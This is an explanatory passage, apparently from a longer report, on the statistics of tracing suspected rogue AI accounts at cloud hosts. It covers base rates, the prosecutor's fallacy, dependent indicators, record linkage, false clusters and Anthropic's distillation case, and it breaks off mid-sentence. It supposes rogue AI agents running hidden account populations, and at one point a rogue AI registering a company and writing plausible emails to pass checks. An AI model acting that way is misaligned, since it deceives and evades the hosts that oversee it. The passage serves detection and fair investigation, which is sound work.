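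*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against using the upper bound in later calculations, because a deliberately cautious figure can lead to bad predictions or decisions, and says it is better to use everything known about the likely rate. Suppose the host finds no false flags among 33,000 innocent accounts. If it treats the upper bound of 1 in 11,000 as its estimate, it will expect a precision of 50%. If it assumes that every false-positive rate was equally likely before the test, its average estimate becomes about 1 in 33,000, and the expected precision rises to 75%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting assumption, gives about 86%.

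This disagreement supports the paper's argument, because the same test results lead to quite different conclusions about a flagged customer. The bound is still a reasonable way to check a supplier's claim, but it is less suitable for estimating how likely a particular customer is to be rogue. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the excess caution compounds when someone combines several such bounds.

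### Which accounts to use as the reference population

The base rate depends on which accounts the investigator counts, which might be all customers, customers who rent graphics processors (GPUs), or customers who use the same framework as the suspect. Rogue accounts form a larger share of a narrower group, which seems to make the suspect look worse, but the trait that defines the group is then no longer evidence, since every account in the group has it.

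In the same invented example, suppose all 500 rogue accounts use one framework and rent GPUs. The same framework runs on 49,995 innocent accounts, 40,000 of which also rent GPUs. The host has 250,000 GPU renters in total. The investigator finds that a customer who rents GPUs also uses the framework.

| Reference population | Base rate | Share of innocent accounts with the framework | Odds that the matching account is rogue |
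|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 to 100 |
| GPU renters | 1 in 500 | 16% | 1 to 80 |
| Users of the framework | 1 in 101 | 100% | 1 to 100 |

The framework match multiplies the odds by 100 if we start from all customers and doesn't change them if we start from users of the framework, so both calculations end at 1 to 100. The odds are slightly higher if we start from GPU renters, because that calculation also uses the fact that the suspect rents GPUs, which excludes about 10,000 innocent users of the framework who don't.

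The serious mistake is to take the base rate from one group and the match probability from another. Starting with 1 in 500 for GPU renters and using the 1% figure for all customers gives odds of about 1 to 5, when the correct odds are 1 to 80. An investigator can easily do this without noticing, for example by examining only accounts that a colleague already picked out for using the framework and then citing the framework as new evidence.

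Narrowing the group can also leave out part of the rogue population. If half the rogue accounts paid for a hosted model and rented no GPUs, a search of GPU renters would miss those 250 accounts, and the odds that a matching renter is rogue would fall to 1 to 160.

Courts face the same problem when a suspect has relatives. In *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010), the US Supreme Court considered the sexual assault conviction of Troy Brown, a Nevada man. A state expert had testified that about 1 person in 3,000,000 would share the DNA profile from the crime, and that the chance of a brother matching was 1 in 6,500. Laurence Mueller, a biologist who reviewed her testimony for the defence, put the chance for a brother at 1 in 263, and the chance that at least one of four brothers would match at 1 in 66. Two of Brown's brothers lived close to the victim, so the figure for unrelated people did not cover everyone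 who might have left the sample.

Cloud customers can resemble each other for similar reasons. Two people who attended the same OpenClaw installation event are far more likely to match than two customers picked at random. If the suspect might be one of those attendees, the match probability should be calculated for that group. A passage in the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Presentation of DNA evidence* calls a match probability "personal" because it depends on the calculation the scientist thinks appropriate. Investigators should say which population their figure describes. For frameworks and models, the public counts are too rough to give a reliable figure, and the host's own records would be better.

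### Doubt about whether any rogue population exists

The example so far has assumed that the invented host knows it has 500 rogue accounts, but a real host would not know whether it had any. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that 500 of the customer accounts are rogue and a 90% chance that none are. Each account's prior probability of being rogue (its probability before the test) is then 10% of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. A flag raises it to about 0.09%, a tenth of the earlier figure for a flagged account.

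The 0.09% figure is a weighted average of two cases. A flagged account has a 0.9% chance of being rogue if the population exists and no chance if it doesn't. Good evidence that the population exists would therefore raise the probability for every flagged account, but not above 0.9% without further evidence about the account itself.

The number of flags can provide some of this evidence. The host should expect 50,000 flags, all of them false, if there is no rogue population, and 50,445 if there is one. If innocent accounts trigger the test independently, the count will usually fall within about 450 of its expected value, so the likely ranges for the two cases overlap a good deal. A count of 50,445 would be about seven times as likely if the population existed, which would raise the investigators' probability that it exists from 10% to about 45%. A count of 50,000 would instead lower that probability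 from 10% to about 1.5%.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, trace this kind of test to the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist. The psychologist ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, but a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed dividing the excess over the expected number by its standard deviation and treating a result of 2 or more as a sign that some effects were real. The invented host's count of 50,445 gives almost exactly 2.

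Donoho and Jin extend the method by repeating the comparison at many thresholds, from lenient to strict. They also identify conditions in which an analyst can detect that a few effects are real but cannot estimate them individually. Similarly, a cloud host might have good reason to believe that some of its customers are rogue without being able to identify any of them.

The host would need to know its false-positive rate very precisely. If the true rate were 1.01% instead of 1%, innocent accounts alone would produce 50,500 flags, which is more than the rogue population was supposed to explain. Innocent accounts also don't trigger a test independently of one another, although Donoho and Jin's method assumes they do. One popular software update could add thousands of flags in a day.

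The number of flagged accounts is much better evidence of a rogue population when false flags are rare. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1.1 million, the host would expect four or five flags if there were no rogue accounts and about 455 if there were 500. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, the host would expect only about 45 false flags. A count of 455 would be too high to explain by chance, although investigators would still have to rule out a new product that sets off the test.

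### Why a rare match doesn't mean probable guilt

In the original example, a matching account is 0.9% likely to be rogue, even though just 1% of innocent accounts match. Concluding that it is 99% likely to be rogue confuses the probability that an innocent account matches with the probability that a matching account is innocent. This error is known as transposing the conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy.

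The prosecutor in the Brown case made this mistake when he turned the 1 in 3,000,000 match probability into a claim that the jury could be "99.999967 percent sure". The state later conceded the error, but the Supreme Court still considered the DNA match powerful evidence. A match that rare makes a strong case when other evidence has already reduced the suspects to a small group, and Brown lived near the victim and had been out that night in clothes like those she described.

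When investigators find a suspect by searching a database, the match may be their only evidence. Police call this a cold hit. According to Oxford University Press (2025), the FBI reported its first cold hit in July 1999, when a search linked sexual assaults in Washington with others in Florida and led to a man's conviction.

The murder trial of John Puckett shows how people can overestimate or underestimate the strength of a cold hit, a match found by searching a database. *DNA matches aren't always a lock* (Felch and Dolan, Los Angeles Times, 2008) and *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (Washington Monthly, 2010) both describe the case. Police compared damaged DNA from a 1972 murder with 338,000 profiles of convicted offenders, and only Puckett's matched. The jury heard that a random person had a 1 in 1.1 million chance of matching. The judge did not let the defence tell the jury that police had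 found Puckett through a database search, or that such a search had about a one in three chance of producing a coincidental match.

Washington Monthly gets the one in three figure by dividing 338,000 by 1.1 million. This is the expected number of matches if nobody in the database left the sample. The chance of at least one match is slightly lower, about 26%. Treating either figure as the probability that Puckett was innocent would transpose the conditional again, this time in the defendant's favour.

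That probability depends on who else could have left the sample. Suppose, for illustration, that 3.3 million people could have left it, including everyone in the database, and that each was equally likely to be the source before any DNA was compared. About 2.96 million of them were not in the database, and on average 2.7 of those would match by coincidence. Puckett would then be one of about 3.7 people with a matching profile, which gives a 27% chance that he was the source. If police had tested only him and found the same match, the chance would have been 25%. The real jury also heard from the three victims of the sex crimes that led to his 1977 convictions. The prosecution had no other physical evidence against him. The judge kept the jurors from hearing about another man, who was the lead suspect in the original investigation.

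The small rise from 25% to 27% illustrates a result from Balding and Donnelly (1996), *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search*. They argue that a single match from a database search is slightly stronger evidence than a match with the only person tested, because the search also excludes everyone else in the database. The case as a whole may still be weaker if there is little other evidence. The US National Research Council recommended multiplying the match probability by the size of the database, which makes the match look much weaker. Balding still thought the council was wrong in *The DNA database search controversy* (2002).

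Much of the disagreement is about which question to ask. Balding and Donnelly explain that the multiplied figure applies to whether the source is anyone in the database, while a court wants to know whether the source is the defendant. If everyone in a database of N people was equally likely beforehand to be the source, the claim that the source is in the database starts out N times more probable than the claim that it is the defendant, but the evidence for it is N times weaker, so both calculations give the same final probability.

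Coincidental matches happen. In 2004, Chicago police matched DNA from a burglary to Diane Myers, who was in jail when the burglary happened. Investigators can look for the same kind of alibi in a host's records, for instance by checking whether a flagged account was active when a rogue agent used the service.

Balding and Donnelly's argument only partly applies to rogue accounts. They imagine a DNA database of every person on earth in which exactly one profile matches the sample. Laboratory errors aside, that person must be the source, because someone left the sample. A rogue AI population, however, may not exist. If a host searched five million innocent accounts for a trait with a match probability of one in a million, it would find five matches on average, and excluding all the other accounts wouldn't make any of those five guilty. The comparison with DNA works better when investigators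 start from an event that some account must have caused, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face.

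## Combining several indicators

A critic of these calculations could reply that investigators rarely rely on one trait. Many customers run OpenClaw, many use a Qwen model and many rent machines in Frankfurt, but far fewer do all three. Each added detail should shrink the list of matching accounts until only one operator's accounts remain, even though every detail is common.

### The precedent of browser fingerprints

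Web browsers are the best-known case of this. A browser tells websites its version, language, time zone, screen size and other settings, and most of these details are common to many people. For *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (2010), Eckersley set up a website that recorded eight such traits from each visitor. Of the 470,161 browsers in the collection, 83.6% had a combination of traits that no other browser there had.

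In *Hiding in the Crowd*, Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry (2018) repeated the measurement with more traits and over four times as many fingerprints, and found that a far smaller share of the fingerprints were unique.

| | Eckersley | Gómez-Boix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | 470,161 | 2,067,942 |
| Visitors came to | A website about browser tracking | Weather and political news pages of a large French website |
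| Traits | 8 | 17 |
| Unique fingerprints | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Information from the time zone | 3.04 bits | 0.16 bits |

One bit of information halves the number of candidates. Time zone provided about three bits among Eckersley's visitors but almost none on the French site, where 98% of visitors were in the same time zone. A trait's value as evidence therefore depends on the population, just as a framework's match probability does.

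A fingerprint is more likely to be unique in a smaller population. When Gómez-Boix and colleagues drew random samples of 118,934 fingerprints, the size of an earlier study, 56% of personal computers were unique, compared with 35.7% in the full data. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (Berke, Ghazi and colleagues, 2025) fits this pattern. About 60% of its 8,400 American participants had a unique fingerprint, according to a summary on the research site Lantern. A combination of indicators that is unique among a few thousand cloud accounts may therefore have many copies among five million.

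The French data also contain good evidence for the critic. Only about 35% of the unique fingerprints on personal computers included a value that nobody else had. The others were unique only in how they combined values that other computers also had.

Phones were much more alike. Only 18.5% had a unique fingerprint, and the largest group of identical phones had 13,241 members, against 1,394 for personal computers. Gómez-Boix and colleagues say this is because phones have much more constrained hardware and software, and many people buy the same model. Rented machines that start from the same cloud image are probably similar. In 2010, Eckersley noted a similar exception for employers who install identical software on all their computers, which makes the computers hard to tell apart. He found signs of several identical systems behind 2,585 internet addresses.

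Unrelated people can also share a combination of indicators that nobody else has. In Eckersley's data, 5.3% of browsers shared their fingerprint with exactly one other browser, forming about 12,500 pairs. Some of these pairs may be one browser counted twice, because people delete their cookies and change addresses. But most visitors had no connection with each other, so an investigator who treated every such pair as linked would probably have connected thousands of strangers.

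A rare combination can also easily arise by accident. Gómez-Boix and colleagues made one realistic change, such as to the language list or the installed fonts, to each of a set of fingerprints that more than 50 visitors shared. On personal computers, over 85% of the altered fingerprints were unique. A cloud customer who changes one setting in a popular image may end up with a configuration that no other customer has, without trying to hide anything.

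### Why multiplying the shares goes wrong

The critic's argument is correct if the traits are independent, meaning that having one makes an innocent account no more or less likely to have another. Suppose the invented host with 5,000,000 accounts looks for an open port, a header, a command time limit and a way of masking passwords, and each appears on 1% of accounts. The chance that an innocent account has all four is then 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million. The host would expect only 0.05 innocent matches among its 5,000,000 accounts, so even one matching account would be very suspicious.

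Now suppose that all four traits are defaults of one framework. Everyone who installs it gets all four, so checking for the last three doesn't rule out any innocent account that has the first. The number of innocent matches is then 50,000, a million times the estimate from multiplication.

The correct calculation uses conditional probabilities. For traits A, B, C and D among innocent accounts:

P(A, B, C, D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

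The vertical bar means "given", so P(B | A) is the share of innocent accounts with A that also have B. Multiplying the plain shares gives the right answer only when each conditional probability equals the matching plain share. For the four framework defaults, the conditional probabilities are all 1, so the product is 0.01 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.01.

Many real combinations probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the four traits are a framework, a model, an image and a small data-centre region, each again found on 1% of accounts, and a popular installation guide recommends all four. Of the framework's innocent users, 40% run the recommended model, half of those also use the recommended image, and a fifth of that group also choose the recommended region.

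| How the traits are related | Share of innocent accounts that match | Innocent matches | Chance that a matching account is rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.05 | 99.99% |
| One installation guide | 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 2,000 | 20% |
| One framework | 0.01 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 50,000 | 1% |

The probabilities in the last column come from Bayes' rule, assuming the host has 500 rogue accounts, all with the four traits. An account that matches on all four could be almost certain to be rogue or have only a 1% chance of it, depending on how many innocent customers also have all four traits. An investigator can't learn that number from the suspect's account.

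Eckersley gives the same warning about browsers. We can add the bits from two traits only if the traits are independent, "which tends not to be the case". Adding the average bits for each of his eight traits gives 55.7, which would mean that about 1 browser in 60 quadrillion shared a typical fingerprint. The whole fingerprint measured 18.1 bits, or 1 in 286,777. Dependence explains only part of this gap, because his sample was too small to show more than 18.8 bits however varied the browsers were.

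Dependence between indicators can also make a combination rarer than multiplying their shares suggests. In 2010, most browsers with the Flash plug-in let websites read the computer's list of fonts through it. A browser that reported Flash but no fonts was unusual, although each was common separately. It usually meant that the owner had installed a Flash blocker. A cloud account might similarly stand out if it used one framework's control panel but masked passwords the way another framework does. This could point to private modifications, so multiplying the shares would understate the evidence.

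A cloud host can often avoid the formula by counting the accounts that have all the traits. If two traits are independent and each appears on 1% of the 5,000,000 accounts, about 500 accounts should have both. If 45,000 have both, the host should treat the two traits as nearly one. The count has to include ordinary, unsuspected customers, because a count of only flagged accounts would just reflect how the host selected them. Outsiders rarely have such data, and they are the most likely to multiply the individual rates instead.

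### How record linkage weighs a match

Statisticians dealt with this problem earlier in record linkage, which means deciding whether two records, such as a census form and a hospital file, describe the same person. Fellegi and Sunter, working at Canada's national statistics bureau, set out a method in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm* (Resnick, 2017) describes that method as still the standard approach.

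For each field, the method uses the probability m that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and the probability u that it agrees when they belong to different people. Agreement has a weight of log₂(m/u), the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so adding weights is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios. Resnick's example is month of birth. Two strangers share it about 1 time in 12, and two records of one person should agree at least 90% of the time. At 90%, agreement adds 3.4 to the score and disagreement subtracts 3.2.

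A pair of accounts that scores above an upper cut-off counts as a link, and a pair that scores below a lower cut-off counts as a non-link. A person reviews the pairs in between. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen error rates, this rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided.

Agreement on a rare value gets more weight than agreement on a common one. If a share p of people have a certain surname and clerks make no errors, two records of the same person both show it with probability p, and two records of unrelated people both show it with probability p². The likelihood ratio is p/p², or 1/p. Agreement on a surname that 1 person in 100 has therefore multiplies the odds that the records belong to the same person by 100, and agreement on one that 1 in 100,000 has multiplies them by 100,000.

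The same calculation works for cloud accounts if each operator uses one framework on all its accounts. A shared framework would multiply the odds of a common operator by 100 if 50,000 of the host's accounts use it, and by 100,000 if only 50 do.

Winkler (2000), in *Frequency-Based Matching in Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage*, tested such weights at the US Census Bureau. With two files of 20,000 records from Los Angeles, the weights raised the number of pairs the program accepted as matches from 12,455 to 13,136. Most of the additional pairs had rare first names and surnames. Winkler did not know which pairs were true matches, so he used his own judgement to set cut-offs that would keep false matches below 1%.

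The rare-name weights helped less with a file from St Louis in which many telephone numbers and other details were missing. Both methods did badly on that file, and the weights increased the number of possible matches from 157 to 269, which gave reviewers more pairs to check. Evidence about cloud accounts may be closer to the St Louis file, since each observer sees only a few layers of an agent's stack.

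*Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* (2019) points out that frequency weights help most with infrequent values, whose frequencies are the hardest to estimate. When a name appeared only once in each file, Winkler simply assumed a two-thirds chance that the records matched. An investigator who finds an unfamiliar framework on two accounts has the same difficulty judging how rare it is.

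Fellegi and Sunter also had to assume independence, but only between groups of related details, such as everything about a surname or everything about an address. An investigator could likewise put a framework's port, headers and time limits into one group and an image's packages, services and inherited host key into another, then give each group one weight.

Indicators from different groups can still be dependent. Resnick notes that two strangers with the same first name are more likely than other strangers to share a surname, because both names vary with ethnicity. Similarly, an installation guide that recommends both a framework and an image would make unrelated accounts that share one more likely to share the other. Resnick corrects for this by multiplying the odds by an extra factor for every pair of fields that agree, but he leaves out interactions among three or more fields, which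 a guide covering the whole stack could easily produce.

How much it matters to correct for dependence depends on how well the fields identify people. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review, describes a comparison in which modelling dependence improved the results when the fields were poor at telling people apart, but made little difference when they were good at it. Frameworks, models and images are poor at telling operators apart, so an investigator who has only these traits has the most need to account for dependence, but may also be the most tempted to multiply them as if they were independent.

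### Ranking indicators by how operator-specific they are

Nobody seems to have published match probabilities for keys, payment cards or private code among cloud customers, so investigators can't weight these indicators exactly. They can still rank indicators roughly by how many unrelated operators could leave each one. The table lists them from most to least operator-specific.

| Indicator | Why strangers rarely share it | How innocent accounts can share it | What to check |
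|---|---|---|---|
| Private key | Two machines practically never generate the same key | A consultant copies it to clients' machines, or an image contains it | The key's age, the image, and who logged in with it |
| Payment card or bank account | A bank issues it to one holder | An agency or reseller pays for its clients | Whether the holder recognises both accounts |
| Unpublished code | Outsiders can't download it | A software agency installs it for clients, or someone leaks it | Who supplied the code |
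| Coordinated timing | Strangers seldom act at the same irregular moments | A shared scheduler starts many customers' jobs | Whether the match continues when something unexpected happens |
| Little-used public framework or model | Few people have chosen it | A course or tutorial recommends it | The number of users at the host |
| Popular framework, model or image | They often do share it | Many people accept the defaults | The number of users at the host |

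The ranking of indicators can change with the circumstances. A private key that came with a cloud image ranks near the bottom, and a stolen card that criminals have traded is weaker evidence than code that has never been shared outside one office.

Timing is the hardest of the strong indicators to judge, because repeated matches seem to add up quickly. A day has 1,440 minutes, so if customers chose their starting times at random, two unrelated daily jobs would start in the same minute once in 1,440 cases. Ten matches on consecutive days are only about as much evidence as one, because daily jobs that start together on the first day will normally do so on the other nine. An investigator who treats the days as independent might raise that probability to the tenth power and greatly overstate the evidence.

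People don't schedule jobs at random times. If a quarter of customers schedule their daily job for midnight, at least 1 in 16 pairs of unrelated jobs will start together. A hosted automation service that launches every client's agent on the hour would produce even more matches. Timing is better evidence when activity follows an unpredictable event, for instance if the host suspends one account and another takes over its unfinished task four minutes later.

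Strong indicators can depend on each other too. Suppose a marketing agency runs a price-checking agent for 300 shops, each with its own cloud account. The agency pays for all of them with one card, logs in with one key, installs its own unpublished software and starts every job at two in the morning. The accounts then match on all four strong indicators because of one service contract. Multiplying the four tiny probabilities of a chance match would help rule out coincidence, but it wouldn't rule out a shared contractor.

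To tell such an agency from a rogue population, the host needs other evidence, such as contracts, clients who know the agency, and a person there who can explain what the agents do and stop them. A rogue AI could register a company and write plausible emails, so the host would have to check the explanation directly with the clients.

### Anthropic's 24,000 fraudulent accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes linking accounts on a scale that a search for a rogue AI population might need. On February 23, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The suspected operators were companies, and the accounts gave access to a model rather than to rented machines, but Anthropic also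 had to work out which accounts belonged together.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic names |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure indicators, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

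Anthropic also mentions matching internet addresses and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners. Its list includes some of the better indicators in the ranking, particularly payment methods and timing. Metadata that led to named researchers would be even stronger evidence if the researchers themselves produced it.

Outsiders can't judge how strong the combined evidence was, because Anthropic does not publish the metadata fields, infrastructure indicators or addresses. It also doesn't say how many accounts each indicator linked, how many indicators it required, or whether staff reviewed accounts individually. It gives no false-positive rate or count of accounts it later restored. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a precise list would show the accused companies what to change, but totals for errors and restored accounts would reveal much less.

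Anthropic claims high confidence in attributing each campaign to a company, which is different from high confidence in every account. Metadata from a few accounts might prove that a company took part while leaving the links to thousands of others uncertain. If 1% of the 24,000 account links were wrong, 240 customers would have been wrongly included. The announcement doesn't show whether the real share was higher or lower. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because the accused companies are its competitors and it uses the case to argue for export controls on chips.

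Anthropic's example of a suspicious prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on real data. Any office worker might write this, but Anthropic considers it revealing when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. The repetition is good evidence if something else has already shown that the accounts are coordinated. If the only sign of coordination is that the prompts are similar, the accounts could belong to unrelated people using a template from a popular online course.

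Resale made the accounts even harder to interpret. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the accused companies bought it through commercial proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic does not say how this number relates to the total of 24,000.

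A payment method or server shared across that network could correctly link all 20,000 accounts to the reseller, but it would not show that an AI company had sent every request. A student who bought cheap access might have used the same account as a distillation project, perhaps within the same minute. Anthropic could justifiably close the account for breaking its terms, but it would be wrong to attribute the student's requests to the AI company.

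Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers further distillation campaigns. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories diverted their customers' prompts to Claude and presented the answers as their own. If so, some of the text in the fraudulent accounts came from another group of outsiders, people who didn't know they were using Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, also mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys. Tracing a stolen card or key could lead an investigator to the victim of the theft.

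### When two providers report the same fingerprint

Suppose the invented host finds a fingerprint on several accounts it suspects and sends the fingerprint to a second host with 2,000,000 customers. The second host reports that it has found the fingerprint too. Investigators at the first host may feel that an independent company has confirmed their suspicion.

If the fingerprint comes from a framework that 1% of customers use, the second host has about 20,000 innocent accounts that match it. That host would report a match whether or not a rogue population existed, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds. Reports from a third and fourth host would add nothing either, although matches at four companies would look like stronger evidence in a briefing.

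The mistake can also affect a single customer. Suppose an innocent firm has an account at each of the two hosts, and both hosts flag it using the test from the earlier example, which flags 90% of rogue accounts and 1% of innocent ones. If the tests' errors were independent, the two flags would multiply the odds that the firm's accounts are rogue by 90 × 90, or 8,100, and raise the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 45%. But a firm that runs the framework at one host probably runs it at the other. If the second flag always follows the first, for rogue and innocent customers alike, the correct factor is still 90 and the probability is 0.9%.

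The formula for dependent traits applies here unchanged. The second host's false-positive rate must be the rate among innocent customers whom the first host has already flagged, which may be close to 100%.

When one cloud host shares indicators with another, confirmation can become circular. The second host might flag matching accounts only because the first host told it the fingerprint was suspicious. If the second host then publishes a warning, the first may cite it as outside support. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, which is a sensible way to find activity that one company can't see. It also says that partners observed "the same actors and behaviors". This is valuable corroboration if the partners identified the actors from their own evidence, but much weaker if they searched for indicators Anthropic had sent them.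 It is unclear from the announcement which happened.

Reports of similar activity elsewhere don't show that particular accounts are linked either. The Hacker News notes that a few weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Google had disclosed attempts to extract Gemini's reasoning abilities with more than 100,000 prompts. This makes it more believable that companies try to copy models in this way, but it doesn't test any of the links Anthropic drew between accounts.

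A second provider can confirm a link with evidence that would be unlikely if the link were false. Its billing records might show that the same person paid for accounts at both providers, or its logs might show one agent using a password that only the other had found. The internal hostname that helped link the July attack to OpenAI was evidence of this kind.

The first host can make such a test fairer by describing the suspected accounts in general terms, withholding one operator-specific detail, and asking the second host what its own matching accounts have in common. If the second host names that detail unprompted, a popular framework is an unlikely explanation for the match. The second host should also report how many of its customers have the shared fingerprint and how many of those it examined, so that the first host can tell three suspicious accounts out of three from three out of 20,000.

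## How pairwise links grow into false clusters

Investigators looking for a rogue population normally build a group of accounts from pairs. If A and B have the same operator, and B and C do too, then one operator runs all three. But this reasoning can fail when the pairs are linked only by resemblance, because A can resemble B, and B can resemble C, without A resembling C. For example, A and B might share a payment card, while B and C share only a host key that came with their cloud image. A and C may then have nothing in common.

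Long chains of links are unreliable even when each link is fairly reliable. If each link has a 90% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, there is only about a 35% chance that all ten links connecting eleven accounts in a row are correct.

A single false link can also merge two large groups. Suppose investigators have correctly linked the 300 accounts of a marketing agency and, separately, the 200 accounts of a university laboratory. Then an agency employee and a laboratory technician log in through the same VPN, and someone treats the shared address as a link. If links are transitive, that one mistake leads to 60,000 false conclusions, because it implies that every agency account has the same operator as every laboratory account.

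Pairwise precision, the share of pairs within clusters that really belong together, measures this damage. PatentsView's *Disambiguation Evaluation*, which explains how to check software that groups names in patent records, gives a small example in which a cluster correctly joins General Electric with a misspelling of its name but also includes Motorola Electronics. Before the mistake, the separate clusters for the agency and the laboratory contained 64,750 correct pairs in total. The mistake adds 60,000 false pairs, which lowers precision from 100% to 52%. If one laboratory account later turned out to be rogue, the agency's 300 accounts would come under suspicion too.

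### From 5 billion pairs to one giant cluster

Suppose a host compares 100,000 accounts, each belonging to a different innocent customer. Since n accounts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the host has about 5 billion pairs to test. If the test wrongly links 2 pairs in 100,000, it produces about 100,000 false links, even though it judges 99.998% of pairs correctly.

Each link involves two accounts, so the average account has two false links. An investigator can start at one account, follow its links to other accounts, and then follow theirs. This trail soon ends if each account leads to fewer than one new account on average, but if each leads to more than one, it may continue until it reaches a large part of the host's customers. In the standard random-graph model, where every pair has the same small chance of a false link, a giant cluster therefore forms once the average number of links per account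 passes 1.

We can also calculate its size. Let c be the average number of false links per account and S the share of accounts in the giant cluster. An account stays outside only if none of its links lead into the cluster, which has a probability of about e^(−cS). So:

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

When c is 2, the solution is S = 0.797.

| False links per 100,000 pairs | Total false links | Average per account | Largest cluster among 100,000 accounts |
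|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 0.5 | A few dozen accounts |
| 1 | 50,000 | 1 | Roughly 2,000, but very variable |
| 1.5 | 75,000 | 1.5 | About 58,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 2 | About 80,000 |
| 3 | 150,000 | 3 | About 94,000 |

An investigator who tripled the error rate from 0.5 to 1.5 per 100,000 pairs, perhaps by adding one more indicator to the test, would go from a few small false clusters to one that contained most of the customers. At 2 per 100,000, the test produces 100,000 false links, and the accounts in the giant cluster form about 3.2 billion pairs. An investigator who treats links as transitive would wrongly conclude that all of those pairs are linked, which is 63% of the pairs the host compared.

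The same test produces more false links per account at a larger host, because each account is compared with more unrelated accounts. With 5,000,000 accounts, an error rate of 2 in 100,000 pairs would give each account about 100 false links, and nearly every customer would be in the cluster. To stay below the threshold of an average of one false link per account, that host would need an error rate under 1 in 5 million pairs.

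A host can use this growth to recognise a false cluster. Zanella, Betancourt and colleagues, in *Flexible Models for Microclustering with Application to Entity Resolution*, point out that most statistical models of clustering assume that each cluster grows in proportion to the data. That assumption suits operators poorly, since a customer doesn't open more accounts because the host has signed up other people. The host can repeat the analysis on a random half of its accounts. If one payment card connects 80,000 accounts, about 40,000 of them should still form a cluster. But if the cluster came from scattered false links averaging two per account, the average in the half-sample falls to one, and the largest cluster will probably have no more than a few thousand accounts. The check can mislead, because a real population with very few links between its members would also break up.

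### Where cloud accounts depart from the model

In the model, false links are scattered at random, but a shared address links all its users at once. If 2,000 customers use one provider-wide gateway, linking accounts by address creates 1,999,000 links. Spread over 100,000 accounts, that is an average of about 40 links each, far above the threshold. Yet the resulting cluster contains only 2,000 accounts, because every link is between users of the same gateway. The average number of links is therefore a poor guide to cluster size when a few traits produce most of the links.

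Customers who belong to two such groups create much larger false clusters. Suppose the host has 100 gateways with 1,000 customers each, and investigators link all customers who shared a gateway. During the month, 100 customers, or one in a thousand, move a machine and so use a second gateway, chosen at random. Each move connects two groups of 1,000. The gateways are now linked like the accounts in the model, with an average of two links each, so roughly 80 of the 100 groups merge into one cluster of about 80,000 accounts.

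Real operators often have several accounts, which lowers the threshold. If each operator has five accounts and investigators have correctly linked those, a false link to any one of them brings in the other four. A giant cluster can then form once accounts average 0.2 false links each. At an average of 0.4, or 20,000 false links among 100,000 accounts, the cluster would again contain about 80% of the accounts.

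False links tend to form between similar accounts, so they can be concentrated within one group. If 500 people set up OpenClaw at the same event, a test may link nearly all of them to one another but few of them to anyone else. A host should check how its links are distributed before using the random-graph formula to predict the size of its clusters.

### What happened when researchers clustered Bitcoin addresses

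The best-documented parallel is Bitcoin. Every Bitcoin payment appears on a public ledger called the blockchain, which lists addresses but not names. One user can have any number of addresses, so analysts try to work out which ones belong to the same user.

The most widely used method for grouping Bitcoin addresses by user assumes that if one payment draws on several addresses, the same user controls them all, because the payment needs the private key for each. *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, 2013) applied this shared-input rule transitively. If one payment drew on addresses A and B, and another on B and C, all three were assigned to one user. This reduced 12 million addresses to at most 6.6 million users. The rule also missed links, leaving Mt. Gox, a large currency exchange, split across 20 clusters.

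Private keys are among the most operator-specific indicators, but the rule that cryptocurrency addresses spent together in one payment belong to the same owner has exceptions, such as when several people jointly sign the payment. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) describes the rule as useful in practice though not true in general, and reports "super-clusters" among the groups it produces.

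To find more links, Meiklejohn and colleagues added a rule about change. A Bitcoin user can't spend only part of a sum received at an address, so the payer's software spends the whole sum and sends the remainder back to the payer, often at a newly created change address. The researchers looked for payments in which exactly one of the receiving addresses had never appeared before, and assumed this new address belonged to the payer.

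They had no list of true owners to check this against. Instead they replayed the ledger and counted an error whenever a supposed one-time change address received money again later. Their efforts to reduce the error rate went as follows:

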